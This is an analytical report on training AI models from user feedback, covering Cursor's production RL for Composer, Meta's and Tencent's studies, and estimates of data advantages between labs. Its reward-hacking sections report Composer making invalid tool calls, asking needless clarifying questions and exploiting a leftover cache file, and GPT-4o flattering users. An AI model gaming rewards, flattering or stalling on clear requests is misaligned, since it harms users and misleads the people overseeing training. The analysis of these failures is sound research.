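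According to the survey, production systems also tend to confine RL to one narrow component and leave the software around it unchanged. Few published cases met the survey's standard for a real deployment, because many papers that claim real-world results tested only in a simulator or on historical data. Cursor's accounts are unusual because they describe updating a whole language model several times a day.

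### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains its own coding agent, Composer, mostly in simulated sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that a programmer's computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the programmer is much harder. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and then behaves differently than it would with a real user.

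Training on real sessions avoids both problems. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The current version works for users, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. Cursor condenses billions of tokens from these sessions into rewards.
3. A training step uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, in case the update has made it worse in some unexpected way.
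5. If the results are good, users get the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day and keep the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Data from older versions would make training more likely to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor keeps the exact reward secret. Cassano declined to describe it, beyond mentioning signals that a user was happy or sad about the model's output. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes the available signals in more detail (a harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools and context). Cursor calculates a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's next message. A user who moves on to another feature was probably satisfied, while one who pastes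 in an error report probably wasn't. Heule and Katz use these measures to compare versions of the harness, but Composer's reward probably draws on something similar.

The signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of sessions. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied much of the infrastructure, points out that a simulated task can be run 16 or 128 times from the same prompt. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed, the task is easy for the model, and training can concentrate on what went wrong in the other two. A real user sends a request once. When that user keeps the code, the reason may be a good answer, an easy task or a forgiving user, and only an average over many sessions can separate these explanations. The noise in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of sessions, so halving it takes four times as many sessions. A lab with twice its rival's traffic gets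 a signal only about 30% less noisy.

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving some users the new version and others the old one. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%.

Only a company with a lot of traffic can detect effects this small. Suppose users previously kept 80% of edits and sent dissatisfied replies 10% of the time, and both changes are relative to those rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the first change, a standard test would need about 7,700 sessions per version. The second would need about 145,000, because dissatisfied replies are rarer. A popular editor reaches that number quickly, but a small company might wait months for one result.

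The A/B test shows that training made Composer behave more the way users wanted. But the outcomes it measured are probably close to what the reward measured, so they don't show whether Composer could solve harder problems than before.

Production RL is also limited in what it can do by itself. Nobody gives useful feedback on a model too poor to use, so Cursor has to teach reasoning and tool use in simulation first. Cassano calls this the paradox of the method. Production RL is also wasteful, since the training chips sit idle while the data comes in, and bad experiments disrupt users' work. Dzhulgakov called it "the cherry on top", and Cassano replied that he hoped it would one day play a larger part.

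### Other routes from usage to training

Production RL is one way to learn from users. A lab can also store the records and use them to train a later model, so it does not have to release a new version every few hours.

| Route | What it needs | What it is likely to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Production RL | Heavy traffic, fast releases and a model that is already good | Behaviour in that product |
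| A reward model fitted to user reactions | Many reactions to varied answers | Whatever users can judge well |
| User corrections as targets | Users who fix the output instead of giving up | Recurring mistakes, style and skills the users have |
| Logs used to choose tasks and build tests | Requests, the starting files and a way to check results | Similar work, including outside the product |
| Logs used as training text | A very large volume and good filtering | Broad knowledge of how people do the work |

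A **reward model** is a second model that learns from past reactions to predict how a user would react to a new answer. It lets a lab score answers that no user has seen, so the lab can go back to running many attempts at each task. Copilot's filter was probably a simple example, although Cursor's engineers could only guess that it predicted whether users would accept a suggestion. The danger is that training favors answers with high predicted scores, including some that the reward model overrates.

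**Corrections.** If an agent writes a function and the user rewrites two lines, the lab can use the change in at least three ways. It can treat the user's version as the better of two answers, train the model to imitate that version, or penalise the model more for larger edits. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) finds that different methods have different trade-offs, especially when later users differ from those in the training data. It proposes training several models and using an algorithm to choose among them after deployment, favouring the one whose output users edit least.

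Many corrections are written explanations rather than edits. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) observes that real use rarely produces a numerical reward and mostly produces text, such as error messages and descriptions of what happened. It proposes a method that draws lessons from this text, trains them into the model, and deploys the improved model to collect more text. This would let a lab use records that ordinary RL can't handle, including the many sessions in which a user explains at length what the agent got wrong.

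A good log of user activity can be turned into a task for a model. Naman Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes Cursor Blame, a tool that traces finished code back to the request that produced it. This gives Cursor a real request paired with a solution that a programmer accepted, and Cursor builds the tasks in CursorBench from these pairs.

These tasks are quite different from those in public benchmarks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median solution of 181 changed lines in CursorBench, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a popular set of coding problems. The instructions are also much shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests. In one example, the user complains that a job reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded, and asks the agent to check the logs.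 The logs contain irrelevant warnings, and the cause is a bug in a separate tool that converts the code before it runs. It would be hard to invent many problems like this without having watched people work.

The people whose activity supplies the data don't have to be customers. CursorBench comes from sessions by Cursor's own engineering team, and any frontier lab has plenty of engineers who use its agent every day. Outside users matter more for learning which kinds of work are common. Cursor matches the mix of its training tasks to the most common uses of its product. A lab that sees only its own staff's work would probably get that mix wrong for accountants or lawyers.

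**Training text.** A lab can also train directly on records of user activity, much as it would on any other text. Grok 4.5, a general model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained together in 2026, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, according to Cursor. The data included records of people working with codebases and software tools.

### Which routes improve general capability

Dzhulgakov roughly divides training into further pretraining and imitation, which give a model new knowledge, and RL, which sharpens its behaviour. If that's right, logs used as text should help more widely than production RL does. The division isn't strict, however. During Composer 2's simulated RL, both the average score and the score for the best of several attempts rose, which suggests that the model was producing solutions it couldn't produce before, as well as giving its usual best answer more reliably.

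Composer 2's results also give some idea of how much product-shaped training helps on other tasks. Cursor built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, through further pretraining on code and then simulated RL. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench (61.3 against 36.0), 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, and 9 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Cursor ran both models in its own harness. Kimi's developers had reported a higher SWE-bench score for their model, which would reduce Composer's gain to less than a point. The improvement was largest on the tasks closest to the product. This was partly by design, since Cassano says Cursor cares only about software engineering inside Cursor.

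*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) takes a similarly modest view of what deployment can teach. It studies agents that learn from their work after release. It also gives them seven standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following to check that this learning hasn't damaged their general ability, and nobody seems to expect a large improvement on those tests.

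Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August 2026, describes how a later general model was trained. It lists curated data written by models, worked examples that Grok 4.5 regenerated, and RL on a wide range of agent tasks. It doesn't mention production RL. Cursor may have left that out for commercial reasons, but the announcement doesn't support the idea that live user rewards drove the improvement.

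A data flywheel is therefore more likely to affect a general capability index through tasks, tests and training text than through five-hour updates. The first three routes are slower and depend less on having the most users in a given week.

### When the reward is wrong

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In production RL, a fault in any part of the system can cause it, including the code that collects the records.

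Composer's first documented case arose because Cursor was discarding training examples that contained invalid tool calls. An agent calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and a call is invalid if its format contains a mistake. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task that Composer completes only 30% of the time, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call carries no penalty because the example is discarded. Training therefore made genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely, and Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it would probably have failed. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

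The second case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward was based on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often appropriate, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking them once the request was clear. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was declining, and they changed the reward. They report that the share would otherwise have fallen steeply.

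Both tricks rely on an option that earns zero reward. Tab's training includes one deliberately, because users want Tab to stay silent when it has nothing useful to add, while Composer's training included one by accident. Judging by the reward alone, Composer's training would have seemed to be going well, but Cursor caught the problem because it also tracked how often Composer edited anything. A measure such as Keep Rate has the same weakness, since an agent can raise the share of its code that survives by attempting only easy edits.

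Simulated training has its own reward hacks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a codebase. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from it. Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is easier to get away with in simulation, where it just raises the score, than in production, where users trying to get their work done complain. They also argue that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want.

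User feedback is an imperfect training signal because users sometimes want things that are bad for them. OpenAI found this out in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter people, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings had probably amplified the effect because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

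A second reward can do this without any change to the first. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have no weight, the honest reply scores 0.2 higher. If ratings count half as much as the primary reward, the two replies tie at 1.05. With any more weight on ratings, training favours the flattering reply, even though the primary reward still correctly scores the honest one higher.

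OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests before deployment measured flattery, so they had no data to support their concern. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was ill-suited to detecting flattery because it partly relied on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training.

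OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Afterwards it said it would add tests for flattery and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B results look good.

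Coding agents have some protection against this kind of failure, because flattery doesn't make a program run. But a programmer may keep code with a security hole that nobody notices for a year, and measures of user satisfaction will count that code as a success.

### Feedback on longer tasks

When Jackson and colleagues described Composer's training in March 2026, most interactions were short, and Composer got a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expected agents to take on longer jobs in the background and return to the user only every few hours. A lab can learn from each reaction when a user reviews 20 edits one at a time, but it may get only one reaction, at the end, if an agent makes all 20 alone.

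A user's verdict at the end of a job is likely to be more reliable than their reaction to a single edit. Someone looking at a single edit often has to guess whether it will work with the rest of the program, and may accept it just to keep moving. At the end, the user can run the program and see whether it does what they asked for. OpenAI made a similar trade after the flattery episode. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which takes longer to observe but is harder to win with flattery.

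When an agent gets a single reward for a long job, it is hard to work out which of its many decisions deserve the credit or blame, a problem called credit assignment. A session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent makes one bad tool call among hundreds and still finishes the job, the mistake barely affects the final reward.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more targeted kind of feedback. When the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for instance, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point listing the tools that did. The hint made the bad call less likely and a valid one more likely. Cursor then trained the model, at that step only, to bring its probabilities without the hint closer to those with it. Cursor doesn't say that any of the hints came from users. But a user who writes "you should have checked the logs first" has supplied nearly everything such a hint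 needs, so the technique could make ordinary complaints more valuable as training data.

Longer tasks also slow the cycle down. A five-hour cycle can't use the result of an eight-hour task unless it accepts data from an older version of the model. Cassano says Cursor was still trying to shorten the cycle while it worked out the right settings, but that it would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew. With fewer verdicts coming in, a lab with little traffic would struggle to fill a large batch before its data went stale, which should favour whichever lab has the most users. Better credit assignment should reduce that advantage, since it lets a lab learn more from each session.

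## How much user feedback has improved models

Companies rarely publish how much they gain from user data. The best public figures come from two chat products at Meta, a code-completion tool at Tencent and a simulation with very small models. In the live products, training on users' reactions, conversations or edits usually raised measures of use or satisfaction, by a few percent to about 50%. None of the product studies shows that the data also improved the model's results on an independent test of capability.

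### Meta's chat products

The cleanest experiment used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users of Meta's assistant can attach to a reply. About one reply in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million past replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave predicted hearts no weight in the first, a small weight in the second and a larger weight in the third. Users got one of the three at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

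Hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and by 28% with the larger one. Hearts are rare, so the 28% rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The size of the smaller gain is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. Because assignment was random, there is little doubt that the training caused the larger gain.

The model's average helpfulness score, from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences, fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. Han and colleagues report no public benchmarks, so this score is the closest there is to an independent check. The visible change was mostly in tone. Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. People often put a heart on a goodbye, so the model with the larger weight said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes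 when the user was not ending the conversation.

The predicted hearts were still useful for choosing which models to release. Across ten earlier models, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta later saw in live tests. A company with this data can predict quite accurately which of two models its users will like more, which is a commercial advantage even if neither model is more capable.

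*CharacterFlywheel* describes a longer effort, covering 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed eight of these versions after the public launch in July 2024 and ran a seven-day A/B test on each. The tests measured breadth (how regularly people used the product during the week) and depth (how much they used it if they used it at all). Seven of the eight versions improved on the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

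User feedback accounts for only part of those gains. The team added image generation during the same period, and the first version raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate test. The main reward came from paid annotators who compared replies. The team found users' own reactions too easy to exploit in RL, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is saying something nice. It used predictions of those reactions only to help choose training examples.

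One version also got worse. Version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time when scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, which looked like the best result so far, but only 43.7% of the time when scored by one trained on internal traffic. In the live test, breadth was flat and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had overfitted the reward, and it kept later versions below a 65% win rate.

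The public benchmark comparison ends with version 7, the last version before launch. Version 7 scored 50.5% on the MATH benchmark, while the Llama model it started from scored 68.0%. On MBPP, a test of simple programming, the scores were 66.6% and 86.0%. Feedback from public users could not have caused these drops, since the product had not launched, but the results show how much training for engagement can reduce a model's capability. The eight later versions might have recovered some of the loss or lost more.

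### Code completion at Tencent

The code programmers write should be a better training signal than heart reactions. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, describe how Tencent trained the completion model in its CodeBuddy assistant on what programmers eventually wrote. When the model is asked to fill a gap, the software records the text on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer switches files or changes the surrounding text, the software treats whatever fills the gap as the right answer. A larger model trims that code to the length of a sensible suggestion, filters remove faulty or unsafe examples, and the completion model learns to imitate the rest.

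Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's own staff.

Acceptance can rise because a model makes fewer bad suggestions, as it did for Cursor's Tab model. The share of all new code that came from the model is harder to raise that way. It grew from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.1% to 40.6% outside, a relative gain of 9% to 13%, compared with 39% to 50% for acceptance. The growth in the model's share of code is probably a better guide to how much more useful the tool became.

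This is weaker evidence than Meta's A/B tests because the internal figures compare one month with another, and other things could have changed in between. Dong and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated improvements in how they extracted, checked and mixed the examples. They kept the main training set at 50,000 examples, so they were mostly getting more out of the same amount of data. CodeBuddy had about 10,000 daily users making 273 requests each, or 2.7 million requests a day. The training set was less than 2% of that number, so a lab wouldn't need an enormous user base to copy the result.

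In a separate test on Python, scores also rose, though unevenly, as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. But the score was BLEU, which measures how closely the model's text overlaps with a reference answer, and the test came from the same kind of use as the training data. The team gave little weight to public benchmarks, arguing that they miss the messy logic of real company code. That's a fair complaint, but the results don't show how much the model improved at programming and how much it just got better at guessing what people were about to type. The base model also had only 6.7 billion parameters, and a frontier model would presumably learn less from the same corrections.

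### When feedback makes a model worse

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) varied who decides which attempts a model learns from. The experiments follow 127 simulated "lives" of models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. In most, the model attempts 30 shopping tasks in a simulated store each day, a judge picks the attempts worth learning from, and the model trains on those overnight. The model is then tested on tasks it never practises and scored out of 100.

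When the judge had access to the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged itself, the score reached 55 after one week but fell to 27 after two. In five runs, each a year long, the model judged itself and also received the user's comments. The average score in those runs ended at 5, well below where it had started.

Learning from users' reactions worked only if the judge could tell approval from politeness. One judge counted warm thanks for a failed attempt as praise, and three of its five lives fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. A stricter judge accepted only about two lessons a day but kept four of five lives at 53 to 60 for two weeks. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

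In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had done the job. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the examples it accepted were failures. The larger model's pass rate on its exam tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

Across 97 two-week shopping lives, models with more failures among their lessons ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures. The first night is a better test. Of the 20 models that learned from reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or below. None of the other 13 ended that low.

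This study does measure capability on unseen tasks, and the gain with a reliable judge is very large. But the model learned a fairly trivial skill, completing a purchase, which frontier models already have. The share of tasks on which it bought something rose from 19% to 99%, while the products it bought matched the requests slightly less well than before. The finding more likely to carry over to frontier models is that mistaken feedback makes a model worse, especially where users can't check the work as easily as programmers can.

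### Diminishing returns

None of these studies says what happens when one lab has, say, three times the data of another. A common way to model this splits a model's error into a floor that no amount of data removes and a reducible part that shrinks as the data grows:

error = floor + *k* × *N*^(−*a*)

Suppose the reducible part of a model's error is *kN*^(−*a*), where *N* is the amount of useful data, *k* is a constant, and *a* sets how fast the returns diminish. Multiplying the data by *R* then multiplies the reducible error by *R*^(−*a*). With an illustrative value of 0.1 for *a*, doubling the data leaves 0.933 of the reducible error, and ten times the data leaves 0.794. If an agent fails 30% of its tasks and more data can't bring that below 10%, doubling the data lowers the failure rate to 28.7%, and ten times the data lowers it to 25.9%.

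| *a* | Cut in reducible error with twice the data | Cut with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 50% |

*CharacterFlywheel* allows a rough estimate of *a*. Meta retrained its main reward model as new batches of annotated conversations came in. The September 2024 model correctly predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in the September batch. The December model, trained on three more batches, correctly predicted 74.2% of the same choices. If the training data had grown fourfold, that drop in error would imply an *a* of about 0.05, or about 0.1 if 15 points of the error are disagreements that no model could predict. This estimate relies on guessed batch sizes, and predicting preferences is not the same as fixing software, but the data are of roughly the right kind.

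Fresh data improved models far more than extra old data did. On the December batch, the September model was right 57.5% of the time and the December model 74.2%. In a live test, RL on prompts from the latest model's traffic gave 10.6% more depth than RL on prompts from earlier versions. Old sessions seem to lose value quickly, so current traffic should matter more than lifetime totals. That favours whichever lab has the most users now, but its early start gives it little protection if those users leave.

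Data quality affects *N* in the formula. If half of one lab's sessions are useful for training and only a quarter of another's are, the second lab needs twice as many sessions to match the first. Systematic mistakes are worse than useless records because they raise the floor, the error that more data can't remove. With ten times as many hearts, Meta would have estimated more accurately which responses earn them, but the helpfulness score might still have fallen.

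Labs also have a lot of relevant data that doesn't come from users, such as purchased environments and public code. Suppose usage supplies 30% of a rival's relevant data, and the leader has three times as much usage data and the same amount of everything else. The leader then has 1.6 times as much data in total (0.7 + 3 × 0.3). With *a* at 0.1, the leader's reducible error would be 4.6% lower than the rival's, compared with 10.4% lower if it had three times as much data of every kind.

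The advantage grows if the leader sees tasks that its rivals hardly ever see. If it has twice the data on 90% of tasks and 100 times the data on the other 10%, its reducible error on those rare tasks is 37% lower. The overall cut then rises from 6.7% to 9.7%, provided both kinds of task start with the same error. If half of all tasks were like this, the overall cut would be 22%. A modest lead in volume could matter a good deal if it came with a monopoly on data from, for example, banks' internal software. This assumes that training on common tasks does little to help with the rare ones, which is doubtful for a general model.

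### What economics and search engines add

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models firms that compete over time while their products improve from customer data. It separates across-user learning, in which a firm pools data from all its customers, from within-user learning, in which the product gets better for one customer as that customer uses it. Training the next Claude on coding sessions is across-user learning. An agent that keeps notes on one company's codebase is an example of within-user learning, which helps the lab keep that customer but doesn't improve the next model.

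In their model, a firm's advantage depends on the shape of the learning curves, how the firms' curves differ, how much data each firm has, and what customers believe. The shape matters most here. A big head start helps little if both firms are already on the flat part of the curve. A curve that is steep at first can even help the follower, because the follower's first few million sessions close most of the gap. The leader benefits most when the curve is still rising at a scale only the leader has reached.

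Writing for a general audience, the same economists, Hagiu and Wright, are fairly sceptical of data moats. They write in *Is knowledge power?* that learning from customer data doesn't guarantee lasting barriers to entry, and in *Data-enabled learning* that network effects based on data are usually weaker than standard ones and less likely to lock customers in. A telephone network has the standard kind, since each new subscriber is directly useful to all the others.

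Web search is the best-studied real case. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva et al., 2025) describes an April 2020 experiment in which Cliqz, a small German search engine, answered the same 5,000 queries with different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to all of it, using the same algorithm. Human raters then scored a sample of the results without knowing where they came from.

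For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving at about 20% of the data and were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, so they accounted for the overall gap with Google. This matches the calculation above, where most of a data advantage comes from tasks that rivals seldom see.

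Klein and colleagues also describe a trial at a smaller Chinese search engine. When the engine lost access to suggestions from the market leader's system, its users clicked on its own suggestions 4.6% less often.

The results differ for a large follower. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Microsoft's logs to estimate how Bing's results for new queries improve as people search for them. Each time the number of searches doubles, the click-through rate (the share of searches that lead to a click) rises by about half a percentage point. Over moderate ranges, this curve looks almost the same as a power law with a small *a*. With Google's data, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. In a simulation that allowed for feedback between quality and users, sharing the data left Google's share of US desktop search at 88.9%. Allcott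 and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it relies on strong assumptions.

The two studies can be reconciled by the difference in how much data each company had. Cliqz had so little that its rare queries came up about once a week, while Bing had enough that more data brought smaller gains. A frontier lab with millions of users is probably closer to Bing's position on ordinary programming tasks, but it could be closer to Cliqz's on unusual professional work.

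The comparison with search breaks down in several places, and the differences don't all point the same way.

- A click shows only that a page looked right for a query. The record of a coding session holds far more, so each one could teach much more.
- Search users hardly react to quality. When Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, Bing lost an estimated 3.4 percentage points of market share, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Programmers switch agents easily, so a quality gap should move users faster and the loop should be stronger.
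- A search engine learns about a rare query mainly from that query and close variants of it. A language model can apply what it learns in one codebase to thousands of others, which makes it less costly for a rival to miss the rare cases.
- Rivals can invent coding tasks and check the answers by running them. They can't do the same for what a stranger will click on.

### How many months a data advantage could be worth

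To express a data advantage in months, the missing number is how fast labs reduce error by all means together. Call the time it takes them to halve reducible error *h*. An advantage of *R* times the data is worth *a* × log₂(*R*) halvings, so

lead in months = *a* × log₂(*R*) × *h*

The S-curve used earlier to explain the Epoch index gives a rough estimate of *h*. On that made-up benchmark, cutting failures from 50% to 25% takes a gain of 5.5 index points, which is 2.7 months of progress at 24 points a year or 4.7 months at 14. Real work may improve more slowly than benchmarks do, so the high case below allows six months.

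| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's useful usage data, as a multiple of the rival's | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Share of the rival's relevant data that comes from usage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Resulting advantage in total data (*R*) | 1.1 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| *a* | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Months to halve reducible error (*h*) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| **Lead** | **less than a day** | **about 8 days** | **about 3 months** |

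Most of these inputs are guesses, and the share of relevant data that comes from usage is the least certain. The multiple in the top row already includes the effect of better models attracting more users, who then supply more data, so the lead needs no further adjustment for compounding. Both labs are assumed to be equally good at everything else, including cleaning the data, although Tencent's experience suggests that skill at cleaning could outweigh a threefold difference in volume.

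The lead in the middle estimate amounts to at most about half a point on the Epoch index, which is far too small for the index to detect. Changing any single input from its middle value to its high value still gives a lead of less than a month. A three-month lead requires the leader to have ten times the useful data, along with generous values for the other inputs.

The lead could be much longer on work that rivals rarely see. If a lab has 100 times as much data as its rivals, the middle values of *a* and *h* give a lead of 2.7 months, and raising *a* to 0.2 gives 5.3 months. A lab could therefore be several months ahead at a task such as maintaining old banking software while being a week or two ahead overall.

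User-feedback data realistically gives a lab a lead of zero to three months in general capability, most likely under one month. The formula can't produce a negative lead, even though training on feedback can set a lab back. Version 12 of Meta's character model and the flattering update to GPT-4o were both worse than the models they replaced, although their makers had more users than almost any other company.

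## Which developers hold usage data and may train on it

The estimate in months depends on how much more useful data the leader has than its rival, and user counts are a poor guide to that. A better guide multiplies three things:

usable signal = activity × share that the terms allow for training × share with a clear feedback signal

Sessions or tokens measure activity better than user counts do, since one person may ask a chatbot for two recipes a week while another keeps a coding agent busy all day. The share of sessions with clear feedback signals should be calculated only from sessions that the terms allow developers to train on. If business sessions have the clearest signals but contracts exclude them from training, an average over all sessions will overstate the amount of usable data.

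### A small coding product against a large chat product

Every figure in this comparison is assumed, though the 0.1% borrows the rate at which users of Meta's assistant attached hearts to replies.

| | Chat product | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 100 million | 2 million |
| Sessions per user per week | 20 | 20 |
| Share the terms allow for training | 80% | 30% |
| Share of those with a clear signal | 0.1% | 50% |
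| **Usable sessions per week** | **1.6 million** | **6 million** |

The coding agent has a fiftieth of the users but nearly four times the usable signal. We assume that half of its sessions provide this signal, because a test passes or fails or the user visibly keeps or discards the code.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the lab learned to read subtler signs in chats, such as a user rephrasing a question, and so got a clear signal from 1% of them, the chat product would yield 16 million sessions, far more than the coding agent. If companies made up nearly all of the agent's customers and the terms allowed training on only 5% of its sessions, the agent would yield 1 million, fewer than the chat product. The two totals also aren't equivalent, since a heart is a weaker sign of quality than a passing test.

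### Who has the activity

OpenAI has the largest published user count. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February, CTV News reported. It had more than 1.2 billion by the end of September, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on OpenAI's developer day, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). An OpenAI product lead repeated the 1.2 billion figure on November 2, according to the research firm Sacra.

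OpenAI's agents grew much faster from a smaller base. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June, and about a fifth of them were knowledge workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By the end of September there were over 35 million weekly users, but that total includes ChatGPT Work, so it overstates the growth in coding use.

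The available figures for Anthropic are mostly financial. The company's October filing to go public lists 11,900 customers above $100,000, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. It also cites the data firm TickerTrends, which put Claude Code far ahead of Codex from February to June. But in the four weeks to August 10, Claude Code grew 5.2% and Codex 20.8%.

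Anthropic's advantage in coding activity was probably greatest in the spring. Since old sessions lose value quickly, that advantage would have helped most with models trained over the summer, and less with later ones. The revenue figures are also a poor measure of usable data, since they include customers whose sessions Anthropic can't train on.

There is less evidence on the other three developers. In January, FutureSearch ranked Google first on data, mainly for its archives. Meta has described logging millions of conversations with its AI characters to use in training. SpaceXAI gained coding records through Cursor, which its parent company bought. The request counts published for Cursor's Tab model are not comparable to counts of agent sessions.

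| Developer | General use | Coding and work agents | Training on individuals' data | Training on business and API data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11,900 customers above $100,000 (October 2026) | Claude Code: over $14 billion in annualised revenue (June 2026) | If the user allows it | Only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT: 1.2 billion weekly users (November 2026) | Codex and ChatGPT Work: over 35 million weekly users (September 2026) | Unless the user opts out | Only if the customer opts in |
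| Google | Search, YouTube, Gmail and Docs | — | — | — |
| Meta | Social networks and AI characters | — | Trains on logged conversations with its characters | — |
| SpaceXAI | Grok | Cursor, whose records helped to train Grok 4.5 | — | — |

The dashes are gaps in the evidence and don't mean zero use or a ban on training.

### What individuals agree to

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* let people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company may train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't. Existing users had until October 8 to decide, and the change covered only new or resumed sessions. Anthropic had permission to train on the data of users who agreed about two months before the rush of new Claude Code users that December. The consumer privacy changes of July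 2026 kept this choice, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

OpenAI trains on individuals' ChatGPT conversations and Codex tasks unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If someone who has opted out gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Training by default probably lets OpenAI use data from a larger share of users than asking them would. Anthropic instead makes every user choose. Neither company's policy pages give the share of users who allow training. That share could easily differ by a factor of two between the companies, which would matter as much as a twofold difference in activity.

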